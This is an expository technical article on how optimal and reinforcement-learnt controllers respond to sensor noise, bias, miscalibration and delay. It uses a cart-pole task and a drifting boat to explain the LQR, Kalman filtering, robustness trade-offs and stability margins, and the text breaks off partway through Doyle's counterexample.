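# Is a reward-optimal learnt controller robust to sensor noise it was not trained on?

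## Controllers, rewards and noisy sensors

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A thermostat is one, and so is the software that holds a drone in position. Engineers can write the rule by hand or derive it from the equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds it by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. The trials usually take place in a simulator, because real machines are slow, fragile or expensive, and a simulator can supply the exact position and speed of everything in it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this complete, immediate information with the noise and delays of real systems. A controller may therefore earn the highest possible reward in the simulator and then have to act on sensor readings unlike those it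 was trained on. How much performance does it lose, and does its success in the simulator help predict that loss?

### A cart and a pole

Balancing a pole on a cart is a small, standard task that illustrates these terms. The cart runs on a frictionless track, a free hinge joins the pole to it, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The state is whatever one has to know about the present to predict what happens next, given the action. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, part of a widely used library of test tasks, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reading is what the sensors deliver about the state, and in this simulator the two are identical. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with the same force. Each run starts with each of the four numbers at a random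 value between −0.05 and 0.05, which puts the pole within 3° of upright. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12° from the vertical, when the cart gets more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, so a perfect run earns 500. Often the sum gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

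r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. It also gives more weight to early rewards than to late ones, so a failure partway through a run removes a smaller share of the return. With γ = 0.99, a full run of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3, and a run in which the pole falls after 250 steps has one of 91.9. The failure halves the undiscounted return but lowers the discounted return by less than 8%. The measured loss of return due to sensor noise therefore depends on the choice of γ.

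*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains that control theorists call the environment a plant and use costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning researchers call a controller a policy.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward with the controller in charge. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, whatever the controller would have chosen, and letting the controller take over afterwards. If the pole is 10° to the right and still falling, a push to the right drives the cart back under it and may save the run, while a push to the left probably ends it, so Q differs greatly between the two. If the cart is at rest in the middle and the pole is exactly upright, the two pushes are mirror images and have the same Q. For the best possible controller,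 the gap in Q between the right action and the wrong one is the expected return lost through a single mistake. A wrong sensor reading doesn't move the pole, so it can do harm only by causing such mistakes.

The value function of the best possible controller, V*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the average discounted value of the states s′ that action leads to. V* is unknown at the outset, so the algorithm has to learn from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q and tries actions. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. Over many runs, a fallen pole lowers the estimates for the earlier pushes that caused it. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They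 run the current controller, estimate which changes to its parameters would raise the return, and make a small change in that direction. Neither method is guaranteed to find the optimal policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, and Q-learning may diverge when a function such as a neural network approximates the estimates.

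### Why noise changes the problem

With exact readings, the cart is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) stresses that the effects of an action in an MDP may be very uncertain, but the current state never is. A gust might catch the pole, for example, but the controller would still know the cart's current state.

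A noisy sensor violates that assumption. If the angle reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1°, a reading of 2° to the right can come from a pole that leans 1°, 2° or 3° to the right, and occasionally from one that leans slightly left. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by adding to the MDP a set of possible readings and the probability of each reading in each state.

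A controller in an MDP needs only the current state, but in a POMDP the latest reading does not fully reveal the state, so earlier readings and actions still carry information about where the pole is now. Suppose the equations of motion, applied to the last estimate, predict the present angle with a typical error of 1°, and the new reading has the same typical error. If the two errors are independent, averaging the prediction and the reading reduces the typical error to about 0.7°. The Kalman filter, a classic method for tracking a system's state, repeats this kind of weighted averaging at every step. For the general case, Kaelbling and colleagues use a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and update it with Bayes' rule after every action and reading. Given the belief state, no further detail about the past would improve the estimate. Computing the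 best controller from belief states is intractable in general, so practitioners approximate. The drone controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, receives its last 32 observations together, each made up of 22 numbers, to allow for sensor latency and other delays.

A controller that trained on exact readings had no reason to learn any such weighing, because the latest reading was always the truth. Under noise it takes the action that suits the state it reads, while the pole moves according to the state it is in. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, write this as an average. If T(y | x) is the probability of reading y when the true state is x, and π(y, u) the probability that the controller chooses action u on reading y, then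 in state x it takes action u with probability

Σ_y T(y | x) π(y, u)

A crude controller might push towards whichever side the pole seems to lean. With the 1° random error from before, it would push the wrong way on 31% of steps when the true lean is 0.5°, but on only about one step in 740 when the true lean is 3°.

### How sensors err

Sensor noise, in the broad sense, is any error in the reading that leaves the true state unchanged, such as random jitter.

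| Error | Reading at step t, for a true angle θ(t) | On the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random error | θ(t) + e(t), with a fresh e(t) at each step | A steady 3° reads 3.8°, then 2.1°, then 3.3° |
| Constant bias | θ(t) + b | Every reading is 1° too far to the right |
| Scale (calibration) error | c · θ(t) | With c = 1.1, 10° reads 11° and 0° reads 0° |
| Delay | θ(t − n) | The reading is the angle of n steps ago |
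| Dropped reading | No value | The input is blank, or repeats the last value |

The size of a sensor error doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it will do. Random errors of 1° push the controller both ways and partly cancel over a few steps. If the sensor instead has a constant bias of 1° to the right, a controller that keeps the measured angle at zero and ignores the cart's position will hold the pole 1° to the left of vertical. To keep it there, the cart has to accelerate left at about 0.17 metres per second squared. Starting from rest in the middle, the cart passes the 2.4-metre limit in a little over five seconds.

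The difference is greater when software computes the reading from another sensor. A gyroscope measures the rate of turn, and adding up its output over time gives an angle. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) shows that a constant bias then produces an error that grows in proportion to time, while independent random errors produce one that typically grows with the square root of time. For a small Honeywell gyroscope, Woodman lists a random error of 0.2° after one hour and a bias stability of under 70° an hour. A remaining bias of 70° an hour would produce an error of almost 12° in ten minutes, the whole of the pole's permitted lean, compared with a typical random error of 0.08°. A truly constant bias is easy to remove by averaging the output at rest and subtracting that average, but in practice the bias also changes with temperature and flicker noise in the electronics.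 Even so, when Woodman simulated a navigation system based on a commercial sensor unit, white noise (independent random error) contributed most to the drift.

When readings are delayed, the error depends on how the system is moving. If the pole turns at 50° a second, a reading 0.04 seconds old is wrong by 2°, always towards where the pole has been. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulate this by withholding each reading for a whole number of steps. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, interpolates between stored readings so that a delay can also last a fraction of a step. The controller still needs a number as input when a reading is dropped, so the designer must choose what to substitute. There may also be no sign that a sensor is faulty, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list sensor quality among the things that typically go unobserved in a physical system.

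Other mismatches between simulator and machine change the system or the action, not the sensor reading. *Controller Robustness*, a set of simulated tests from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), covers measurement noise and time delay, but also wrong model parameters, noisy motor torque and motors that overshoot. A bad motor can ruin a run as thoroughly as a bad sensor, but the two faults need separate tests.

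### What "not trained on" covers

In the simplest case, the controller is trained without sensor noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study this setting. The designer has the true state during learning, noise enters only when the controller is deployed, and nobody knows the noise distribution beforehand. A designer who did know it could, in principle, solve the POMDP.

Sensor noise can count as untrained because training had no noise, less noise or a different kind of noise. Many developers do add noise in training. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a drone controller trained with Gaussian errors on every reading, with standard deviations of 0.001 for position and velocity and 0.002 for orientation and angular velocity. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.001 metres for position. A position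 sensor with errors of a centimetre is ten times noisier than in that training. A constant offset of one millimetre is also outside it, despite being a familiar size, because errors that average to zero are poor preparation for an error that does not. The stated purpose of the noise in that project was to imitate the drift of a real position estimate. Drift changes slowly, so the noise imitated it only loosely if the simulator drew new errors at each step, as is usual.

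Training and testing a controller under the same noise does not show whether it is robust to noise it was not trained on. In most of their measurements, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues score each controller in the environment where it trained, reasoning that a real system has no separate training environment.

### The exact optimum, the trained network and the loss

A controller is reward-optimal if it earns the highest possible noise-free return, which is the return when it reads the true state. Grand-Clément calls a policy optimal if it is the best for the given starting states, and uniformly optimal if it is the best for all starting states at once. A policy that is optimal but not uniformly optimal need not act sensibly in states it never reaches without noise. For example, a cart controller that keeps the pole within 2° for all 500 steps is reward-optimal whatever it would do at 8°, but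 sensor noise can cause the pole to tilt that far.

A trained network is at best near-optimal, with a noise-free return below the maximum by some small ε. The score alone does not show where the network loses reward. A controller averages 495 out of 500 if it drops the pole halfway through one run in fifty and is otherwise faultless, or if it always fails five steps early.

The question of robustness therefore has two parts. The first is whether an exactly reward-optimal controller must withstand a given sensor noise, which is a matter of proof. The second is whether a trained network withstands it, when all we know is that the network scores highly. A theorem that every exact optimum is robust would not answer the second question, because a controller just short of the optimum may behave quite differently on readings that were rare or absent in training.

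We also need to measure how well a controller withstands noise. A controller's total loss is its return without noise minus its return with noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this the robustness regret, and they call a controller κ-robust against a particular noise if the regret is at most κ. The definition has to specify the noise because a controller can cope with 1° of jitter and fail under a 1° bias. A controller can also have a low total loss and still perform badly. One that ignores its sensors and always pushes left has a total loss of zero, but it drops the pole almost at once with or without noise.

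A fairer comparison is with the noise-optimal controller, the best one for the stated noise, which may use the whole history of readings. Even this controller will usually earn less than is possible with exact readings. The unavoidable loss is the highest noise-free return minus the noise-optimal controller's return under the noise. The excess loss is the noise-optimal controller's return under the noise minus the return of the controller being assessed under the same noise. For a reward-optimal controller, these two losses add up to the total loss, and one can calculate both in the linear case. For a near-optimal network, the total loss is smaller than their sum by the amount that the network already fell short of the highest return without noise.

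## How noise affects an exactly optimal linear controller

When a system is linear and its cost is quadratic, exact formulas give the best controller and how much noisy readings increase the cost. The cart and pole are close to linear while the pole is nearly upright, because the pole's acceleration is then almost proportional to its lean. However, a reward of 1 per step isn't equivalent to a quadratic cost, because it is the same at a lean of 1° as at 11°. A quadratic cost grows with the square of each deviation, so a lean of 2° adds four times as much as a lean of 1°.

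### The linear-quadratic regulator

Let x(t) be the state at step t, written as a column of numbers, u(t) the action and w(t) a random disturbance such as a gust. A linear system follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without any action, and B how actions change it. The disturbance w (process noise) moves the system itself, unlike sensor noise. Each step incurs a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations and R the penalty for actions, so a designer who wants to use the motors less raises R.

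The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller with the lowest average cost per step when it reads the state exactly. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, give the standard solution, which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix:

u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The matrix P solves the Riccati equation

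P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

This is Bellman's equation for a linear system with a quadratic cost, with P in place of the value function. The total cost of a run that starts in state x is, on average, xᵀPx higher than that of a run that starts on target.

The entries of the gain K determine how strongly the action responds to each number in the reading. The same K is best from every starting state, so the LQR is optimal even in states it rarely visits. If it performs badly under noise, the cause can't be that noise pushed the system into states where the controller was already poor.

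Neither formula contains the size of the disturbances, so the optimal gain is the same in calm air and in gusts, as Lee and colleagues point out. The gain does not depend on the sensor either, because the problem assumes a perfect one.

### The cost of a noisy reading

The effect of sensor noise on the LQR follows from completing a square. Suppose the system is in state x and the controller takes some action u, which need not be the best one. The cost of this step plus the expected future cost, measured by P, is

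xᵀQx + uᵀRu + E[x′ᵀPx′]

where x′ = Ax + Bu + w is the next state. Write M for R + BᵀPB. The terms that contain u are uᵀMu + 2uᵀBᵀPAx. Since MK = BᵀPA, they equal (u + Kx)ᵀM(u + Kx) − xᵀKᵀMKx. The Riccati equation gathers the remaining terms in x into xᵀPx, which leaves

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + E[x′ᵀPx′] = xᵀPx + tr(PW) + (u + Kx)ᵀM(u + Kx)

Here W is the covariance of the disturbances, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Now average both sides over a long run. The next state of one step is the present state of the following step, so the two terms in P cancel, and the average cost per step is

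J = tr(PW) + E[(u + Kx)ᵀM(u + Kx)]

The first term is the lowest cost that any controller can achieve, and even perfect readings don't remove it, because the disturbances keep coming. The second term is a charge for every departure from the action that the LQR would take in the true state. If the sensor delivers x + v, the controller applies u = −K(x + v), and the departure is −Kv. The noise therefore adds exactly

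tr(Kᵀ(R + BᵀPB)KV)

to the cost per step, where V = E[vvᵀ] is the second moment of the sensor error.

This holds for errors of any size. Doubling every error quadruples the added cost. The errors don't have to be Gaussian or independent from step to step, as long as they don't help predict the next disturbance. V includes the square of any constant bias, so a jittery sensor and a biased one with the same V add the same cost for the LQR.

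Additive noise cannot make the loop unstable. With noisy readings the state follows

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) − BKv(t) + w(t)

Whether a deviation dies away or grows depends on the matrix A − BK, which does not include the sensor noise v. Noise of limited size therefore keeps disturbing the system, but the resulting deviations are also limited. A scale error or a delay, by contrast, changes the loop, and stability margins measure how much of either the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The linear model also has no limit at which the pole counts as fallen, so in this model noise can raise the cost but cannot end the run.

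Sensor noise adds more to the cost when the plant needs stronger correction. A simple example is a system described by a single number, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of x² and no penalty on actions. The best action cancels the ax(t) term, so K = a. P and M are both 1, and the added cost is a² times the variance of the sensor error. This is a quarter of the variance if deviations halve by themselves at each step (a = 0.5), and four times the variance if they double (a = 2).

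The added cost depends on M as well as the gain. With a = 1, adding a cost of u² for each action lowers the best gain from 1 to 0.618, so the controller responds less strongly to the readings. But M rises from 1 to 2.618, and the added cost still exactly equals the sensor's variance. The noise disturbs the state less, but the unnecessary actions it causes now add to the cost directly.

### A boat that drifts

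The case a = 1 with free actions is simple enough to work through completely. Picture a boat that has to hold its position along a line. Its distance from the target is x, the current shifts it by a random amount w every minute, and the motor can shift it by any amount u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The position sensor has an independent random error v at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation σv. The disturbance w is also independent from step to step, with standard deviation σw. The cost is the mean squared distance E[x²]. A controller with gain k applies u = −k(x + v), so

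x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) − kv(t) + w(t)

After a while the mean squared distance no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting E[x²] equal to (1 − k)²E[x²] + k²σv² + σw² and solving gives

E[x²] = (σw² + k²σv²) / (k(2 − k))

for any gain between 0 and 2. Outside that range the boat's distance from the target grows without limit.

From here on, costs are in units of σw². With exact readings, the cost is 1/(k(2 − k)), which is lowest at k = 1. At that gain, the motor cancels the whole deviation at every step, leaving only the current's latest push, so the cost is 1. This controller is the LQR, and noise adds σv² to its cost, in agreement with the general formula.

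If the sensor is noisy, correcting the full reading is a mistake, because part of the reading is error. Differentiating the cost with respect to k gives the condition

(σv²/σw²)k² + k − 1 = 0

At the gain that satisfies it, the cost simplifies to 1/k.

| Sensor noise | Best gain | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at the best gain | Unavoidable loss | Excess loss at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σv = 0.1σw | 0.990 | 1.0100 | 1.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
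| σv = σw | 0.618 | 2 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| σv = 3σw | 0.282 | 10 | 3.54 | 2.54 | 6.46 |
| σv = 10σw | 0.095 | 101 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 90.5 |

The last two columns split the LQR's total loss into the unavoidable and excess parts defined in the previous section. The best fixed gain serves as the noise-optimal controller, because adding memory does not lower the cost any further for this boat. When the sensor error is a tenth of the size of the disturbances, practically all of the loss is unavoidable, so no controller could do noticeably better than the LQR. When the sensor error is three times the size of the disturbances, the LQR's cost is nearly three times the achievable minimum, and 72% of its loss is excess.

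The gap widens because the LQR's cost grows with the square of σv, while the cost at the best gain grows roughly in proportion to σv. How close the reward-optimal controller is to ideal therefore depends on the size of the sensor error relative to the disturbances, but neither quantity enters the calculation of K. In rougher water, the LQR would compare better with the best gain, because a large reading would more often reflect a real displacement.

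The lower gain has a price as well. If somebody replaces the bad sensor with a perfect one but leaves k at 0.282, the cost is 2.06, about twice what it could be. Lee and colleagues use a general formula for this kind of penalty. With exact readings, using a gain F in place of K adds

tr(Σ_F(F − K)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(F − K))

where Σ_F is the covariance of the state under the gain F. For the boat, this is 2.06 × (0.282 − 1)² × 1 ≈ 1.06, which accounts for the difference between 2.06 and 1. The matrix R + BᵀPB appears here for the same reason as in the formula for sensor noise: it converts any wrong action into cost, whether the controller chose it because of a bad reading or because of a bad gain.

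### The Kalman filter and the separation principle

For a linear system with Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step, the Kalman filter's weighted averaging is the best use of past and present readings: no other estimate of the state has a smaller mean squared error. If the sensors deliver y = Cx + v, where the matrix C describes which parts of the state they measure, the filter's prediction is

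x̂⁻(t) = Ax̂(t−1) + Bu(t−1)

and its new estimate is

x̂(t) = x̂⁻(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂⁻(t))

The filter gain L determines how far a new sensor reading shifts the prediction. It is large when the sensor is precise and the disturbances are strong, and small when the model's prediction is more reliable than the reading.

What should the controller do with the estimate? The charge for departing from the LQR's action again gives the answer. Split the departure into two parts:

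u + Kx = (u + Kx̂) + K(x − x̂)

Given the readings so far, the estimation error x − x̂ is zero on average, so the expected cost contains no cross-term between the two parts. The actions don't change the size of the estimation error, because the filter subtracts their known effect. The expected cost is therefore lowest when u = −Kx̂, which makes the first part zero. The best controller under noise uses the same gain K as the best controller without noise, but applies it to the filtered estimate instead of the raw reading.

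Control theorists call this the separation principle, because the designer can work out the gain as if there were no noise and the filter as if there were no controller. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) derive it by dynamic programming. The combined problem is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning, namely a POMDP with continuous states, actions and readings, and a reward of −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) at each step.

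If Σ is the covariance of the estimation error, the noise now adds tr(KᵀMKΣ) to the cost per step. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, splits the LQG cost in the same way, into the cost with perfect information and a weighted estimation error. When the sensors measure the whole state, comparing this with the cost of raw readings gives both losses of the LQR exactly:

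unavoidable loss = tr(KᵀMKΣ)

excess loss = tr(KᵀMK(V − Σ))

V − Σ is the amount by which filtering reduces the error variance of the readings. The LQR's excess loss comes entirely from leaving out the filter, not from the gain. For the boat with σv = 3σw, the raw reading has an error variance of 9 and the filtered estimate has one of 2.54. The difference is 6.46, which matches the table, as does the 2.54.

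This also explains why memory can't improve on the boat's best gain. The LQR gain is 1, so the optimal controller moves the boat by −x̂, all the way to where it believes the target is. Its prediction for the next step is then exactly zero, whatever the earlier readings were. The next estimate is just L times the next reading, and the steady value of L is 0.282 for σv = 3σw and 0.618 for σv = σw. A controller with unlimited memory ends up multiplying the latest reading by a constant, because it has already acted on everything that the earlier readings revealed. (With noise that isn't Gaussian, a nonlinear estimate might do better.)

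The boat is unusual in this respect. If each action adds u² to the cost, the LQR gain is 0.618 and the controller corrects only part of the estimated deviation at each step. The rest carries over to the next step, so earlier readings help to predict it. With σv = 3σw, the best controller with memory has a cost of 4.16, compared with 4.28 for the best fixed gain on the latest reading. Memory matters far more when the sensors don't measure part of the state. A controller that receives the pole's angle but not its angular velocity needs at least two readings to determine whether the pole is rising or falling. Even the boat's controller needs some memory if readings arrive late. Venkataraman and Seiler let the controller use only readings from earlier steps, and under that rule the boat's controller has to remember its last action.

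The separation principle suggests that if a controller learnt from exact readings performs poorly under noise, the controller itself need not be bad, and a filter in front of it may recover the excess loss without retraining. This guarantee applies only to linear systems with quadratic costs, and it requires a correct model of the system and the noise. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, cautions that LQG control can lead to misplaced optimism about robustness, because small errors in the system model may make the combined loop unstable.

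### When the filter assumes the wrong noise

Even with a perfect model of the boat, the designer has to build the filter for an assumed level of sensor noise. The real sensor may be noisier than that, so the problem of untrained noise arises here too. The boat's filter and controller together amount to a single gain, so the cost formula also covers this case.

| Gain | Exact readings | σv = σw | σv = 3σw |
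|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for exact readings) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.618 (best for σv = σw) | 1.17 | 1.62 | 5.20 |
| 0.282 (best for σv = 3σw) | 2.06 | 2.23 | 3.54 |

Each gain has the lowest cost only in its own column. For a fixed gain k, the cost rises linearly with the noise variance, with slope k/(2 − k). The slope is 1 at k = 1, 0.447 at k = 0.618 and 0.164 at k = 0.282. Lowering the gain below 1 therefore makes the cost less sensitive to noise but raises it when the sensor is perfect. A lower gain helps only because the sensor errors are independent and partly cancel, whereas a constant bias would displace the boat by the same distance at any gain.

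Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove a general version of this trade-off for filters. Their example is a vehicle that learns to read its position from camera images. Its designers estimate the size of the reading errors from the training data, but the filter is then used where the errors are a different size, for instance in rain. The paper defines accuracy by the filter's mean squared error under the noise it was built for, and sensitivity by how fast that error rises with the variance of the sensor noise, summed over the sensors. For any limit δ on the error, some filter has the lowest possible sensitivity. The theorem shows that this lowest sensitivity falls strictly as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores its sensors, so reducing it always means accepting a larger error. Of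 these lowest-sensitivity filters, the Kalman filter is the most accurate and the most sensitive. The filter that ignores its sensors has zero sensitivity, much like the cart controller that always pushes left.

The proof assumes a linear system whose deviations die away without control, a linear filter with a constant gain, and Gaussian noise. Al Makdah and colleagues extend the result to unstable systems as long as the readings reveal every part of the state that doesn't settle by itself. They leave open the borderline case in which deviations neither grow nor shrink. The boat is an example of this case, but the slope k/(2 − k) shows the same trade-off there directly.

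"Prevents" is a strong word for what they prove. An optimal controller is never the least sensitive one available, but a slightly worse one may be much less sensitive. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small reduction from the best gain barely raises the cost, while the sensitivity falls at once. With exact readings, lowering the boat's gain from 1 to 0.9 raises the cost by 1% and cuts the sensitivity by 18%. Lowering it to 0.8 raises the cost by 4% and cuts the sensitivity by 33%. Larger reductions raise the cost much more, and at a gain of 0.282 the cost has doubled and the sensitivity is down by 84%.

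The paper also gives a formula, with a parameter λ, for the best filter at each point of the trade-off. Rearranging it shows that this filter is a Kalman filter designed for extra noise of variance 1/λ on every sensor. Designing a filter for noisier sensors than it will have therefore makes it less sensitive.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested this in simulation on a vehicle that had to follow a path using position readings. Its controller combined an LQR gain with one of two filters. The Kalman filter assumed the nominal noise variance of 0.1. The less sensitive filter had λ = 0.307, which amounts to assuming a variance of about 3.4. The vehicle followed the path more closely with the Kalman filter at the nominal noise and for small departures from it. The less sensitive filter did better only when the departure was large, as at a variance of 2.5, twenty-five times the nominal value. At that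 variance, the test in effect compared a filter tuned for far too little noise with one tuned for slightly too much, so the result is unsurprising.

A further test used reading errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear weather and in rain. These errors were not Gaussian, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. Of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather had the largest relative increase in error in rain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the relative increase is calculated by dividing by the clear-weather error. That error is smallest for the most accurate filter, so the same absolute increase gives it a larger relative increase.

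The theorem concerns estimation, which is only a means to good control. For the complete loop, Al Makdah and colleagues computed the lowest sensitivity of the control cost for each permitted level of that cost, and again found a trade-off. The curve was the same whether they adjusted the controller's gain, the filter's gain or both. They obtained these results numerically for one vehicle model and left the proof to future work.

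### When the trade-off is small

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a different threat, an adversary with limited energy that adds the most harmful disturbances it can find to the ordinary random ones. The paper compares a controller built to withstand this mixture with the ordinary optimal controller, and examines how much performance a designer gives up by using the robust one when there is no adversary.

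With exact readings, the extra cost depends largely on controllability, which measures how easily the actions can steer each part of the state. An upper bound on the extra cost is small when the actions can easily move every part of the state, and grows when some part is hard to move. A lower bound shows that the extra cost must be substantial if disturbances can easily move the optimally controlled system. For filters, the corresponding property is observability, or how clearly the readings reveal each part of the state. In an example where the state x is a single number and the readings are cx + v, with v the noise, the extra cost of protecting the filter grew as c shrank and the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

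Lee and colleagues simulated an object whose controller takes noisy readings of its position and changes its velocity. One parameter set how much the velocity affects the position in one step. When this parameter was small, the controller had little influence on the position, and the readings carried little information about the velocity. Together, these two weaknesses made the trade-off more severe than it was for control or estimation alone.

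These bounds don't transfer directly to a sensor that is merely noisier than expected, because its errors aren't chosen to do damage. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) notes that Al Makdah and colleagues change the covariance of the noise, which remains Gaussian, whereas an adversary picks an error for each measurement. Still, the dependence on observability makes sense for ordinary noise too, since a filter has to amplify weak readings to get any information from them. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a linearised model of balancing a pole by sight. The lower the point on the pole that the controller observed, the less the readings revealed about the pole's motion, and the more performance it had to give up for protection against the adversary.

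## Tolerating noise versus tolerating a miscalibrated or late sensor

A scale error or a delay, unlike random noise, can make the boat's distance from the target grow without limit, even in calm water, because the size of the sensor's error depends on how far the boat has strayed.

### Gain margin and phase margin

Suppose the boat's sensor multiplies every distance by a factor c. The controller's effective gain is then ck instead of k, so the loop is stable when ck is between 0 and 2. With the LQR gain of 1, this holds for any c between 0 and 2. At c = 2.1, each deviation is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1 times the previous one, so the boat swings from side to side, farther each time.

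The formula for the added cost shows where the difference from random noise comes from. A scale error amounts to a reading error of v = (c − 1)x. At k = 1, with costs in units of σw² as before, the formula gives

E[x²] = 1 + (c − 1)²E[x²]

Random noise adds a fixed amount to the cost, but here the added amount grows with the boat's deviations, which the error enlarges. The cost settles at 1.33 for c = 1.5 and at 5.3 for c = 1.9. For c ≥ 2, no finite cost satisfies the equation.

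The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can be multiplied before the loop becomes unstable. For the boat at k = 1, it runs from 0 to 2. With one sensor and one motor, stability doesn't depend on which of them has the error, so a sensor that reads 10% high has the same effect as a motor that moves the boat 10% too far.

The phase margin is the smallest timing shift that brings the loop to the edge of instability. If the boat swings regularly to and fro, late readings shift the wave that the controller receives. Engineers express this shift as an angle, with 360° for one full swing. At k = 1, the boat's phase margin is 60°. The relevant swing takes six minutes, so 60° corresponds to a delay of one minute, or one step. With this delay, and ignoring the current, the boat follows x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1), so a deviation of one metre leads to the repeating sequence 1, 1,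 0, −1, −1, 0. The current keeps adding new swings, and the old ones never fade, so the mean squared distance grows without limit.

| Boat's gain | Scale factor at which stability is lost | Phase margin | Delay at which stability is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for exact readings) | 2 | 60° | 1 step |
| 0.618 (best for σv = σw) | 3.2 | 72° | 2 steps |
| 0.282 (best for σv = 3σw) | 7.1 | 82° | just over 5 steps |

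For the boat, designing for a noisier sensor also makes the loop more tolerant of scale errors and delays, because the controller responds less strongly to every reading. This doesn't hold in general.

### What the LQR guarantees

The MIT lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) treat both margins as limits on one kind of modelling error. At each frequency, the plant's true response is 1 + δ times the model's response, where δ is a complex number. A real δ changes only the size of the response, while other values also shift its timing. In continuous time and with exact readings of the full state, the LQR keeps the loop stable for every δ whose real part is at least −0.5. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain is halved or raised by any amount, or if the phase shifts by up to 60° in either direction. The result assumes positive penalties on the state and the action,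 and no penalty on products of the two.

*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a page of online course notes, explains the result geometrically. Let L(jω) describe what one trip through the controller and the plant does to a sine wave of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability if L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, because the wave then sustains itself. For an LQR with one action and a penalty of ρu² on it, an identity due to Rudolf Kalman states that

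|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (1/ρ) × (a term that is never negative)

L(jω) therefore stays at least 1 away from the point −1. Multiplying the gain by m is equivalent to moving the critical point from −1 to −1/m. For every m above ½, the new point lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle that L(jω) never enters. A phase shift of less than 60° also moves the critical point by less than 1.

The guarantee requires continuous time. The boat, which acts once a minute, has an upper limit of 2 instead of infinity, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a far lower limit. The system has two states, which the controller reads exactly, and a penalty of σu² on each action. Multiplying the LQR's gain by 1 + 2√σ is enough to destabilise the loop, so at σ = 0.0001 a 2% increase is enough. All digital controllers act in steps, so the guarantee is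 a good guide for them only if the steps are short compared with the loop's response time.

The guarantee also applies only at the plant's input, where an error multiplies the whole action. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) examines an aircraft controller that combines an LQR with an observer that estimates disturbances. The full guarantee holds at the inputs, but the gain on the yaw-rate sensor has an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. A real sensor is unlikely to be wrong by that much, but in other systems the limit for a single sensor can be very small.

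### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978, John Doyle, then a consultant to Honeywell, asked whether any margins remain guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state. His counterexample has two states, one action and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Without control, deviations grow. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1.

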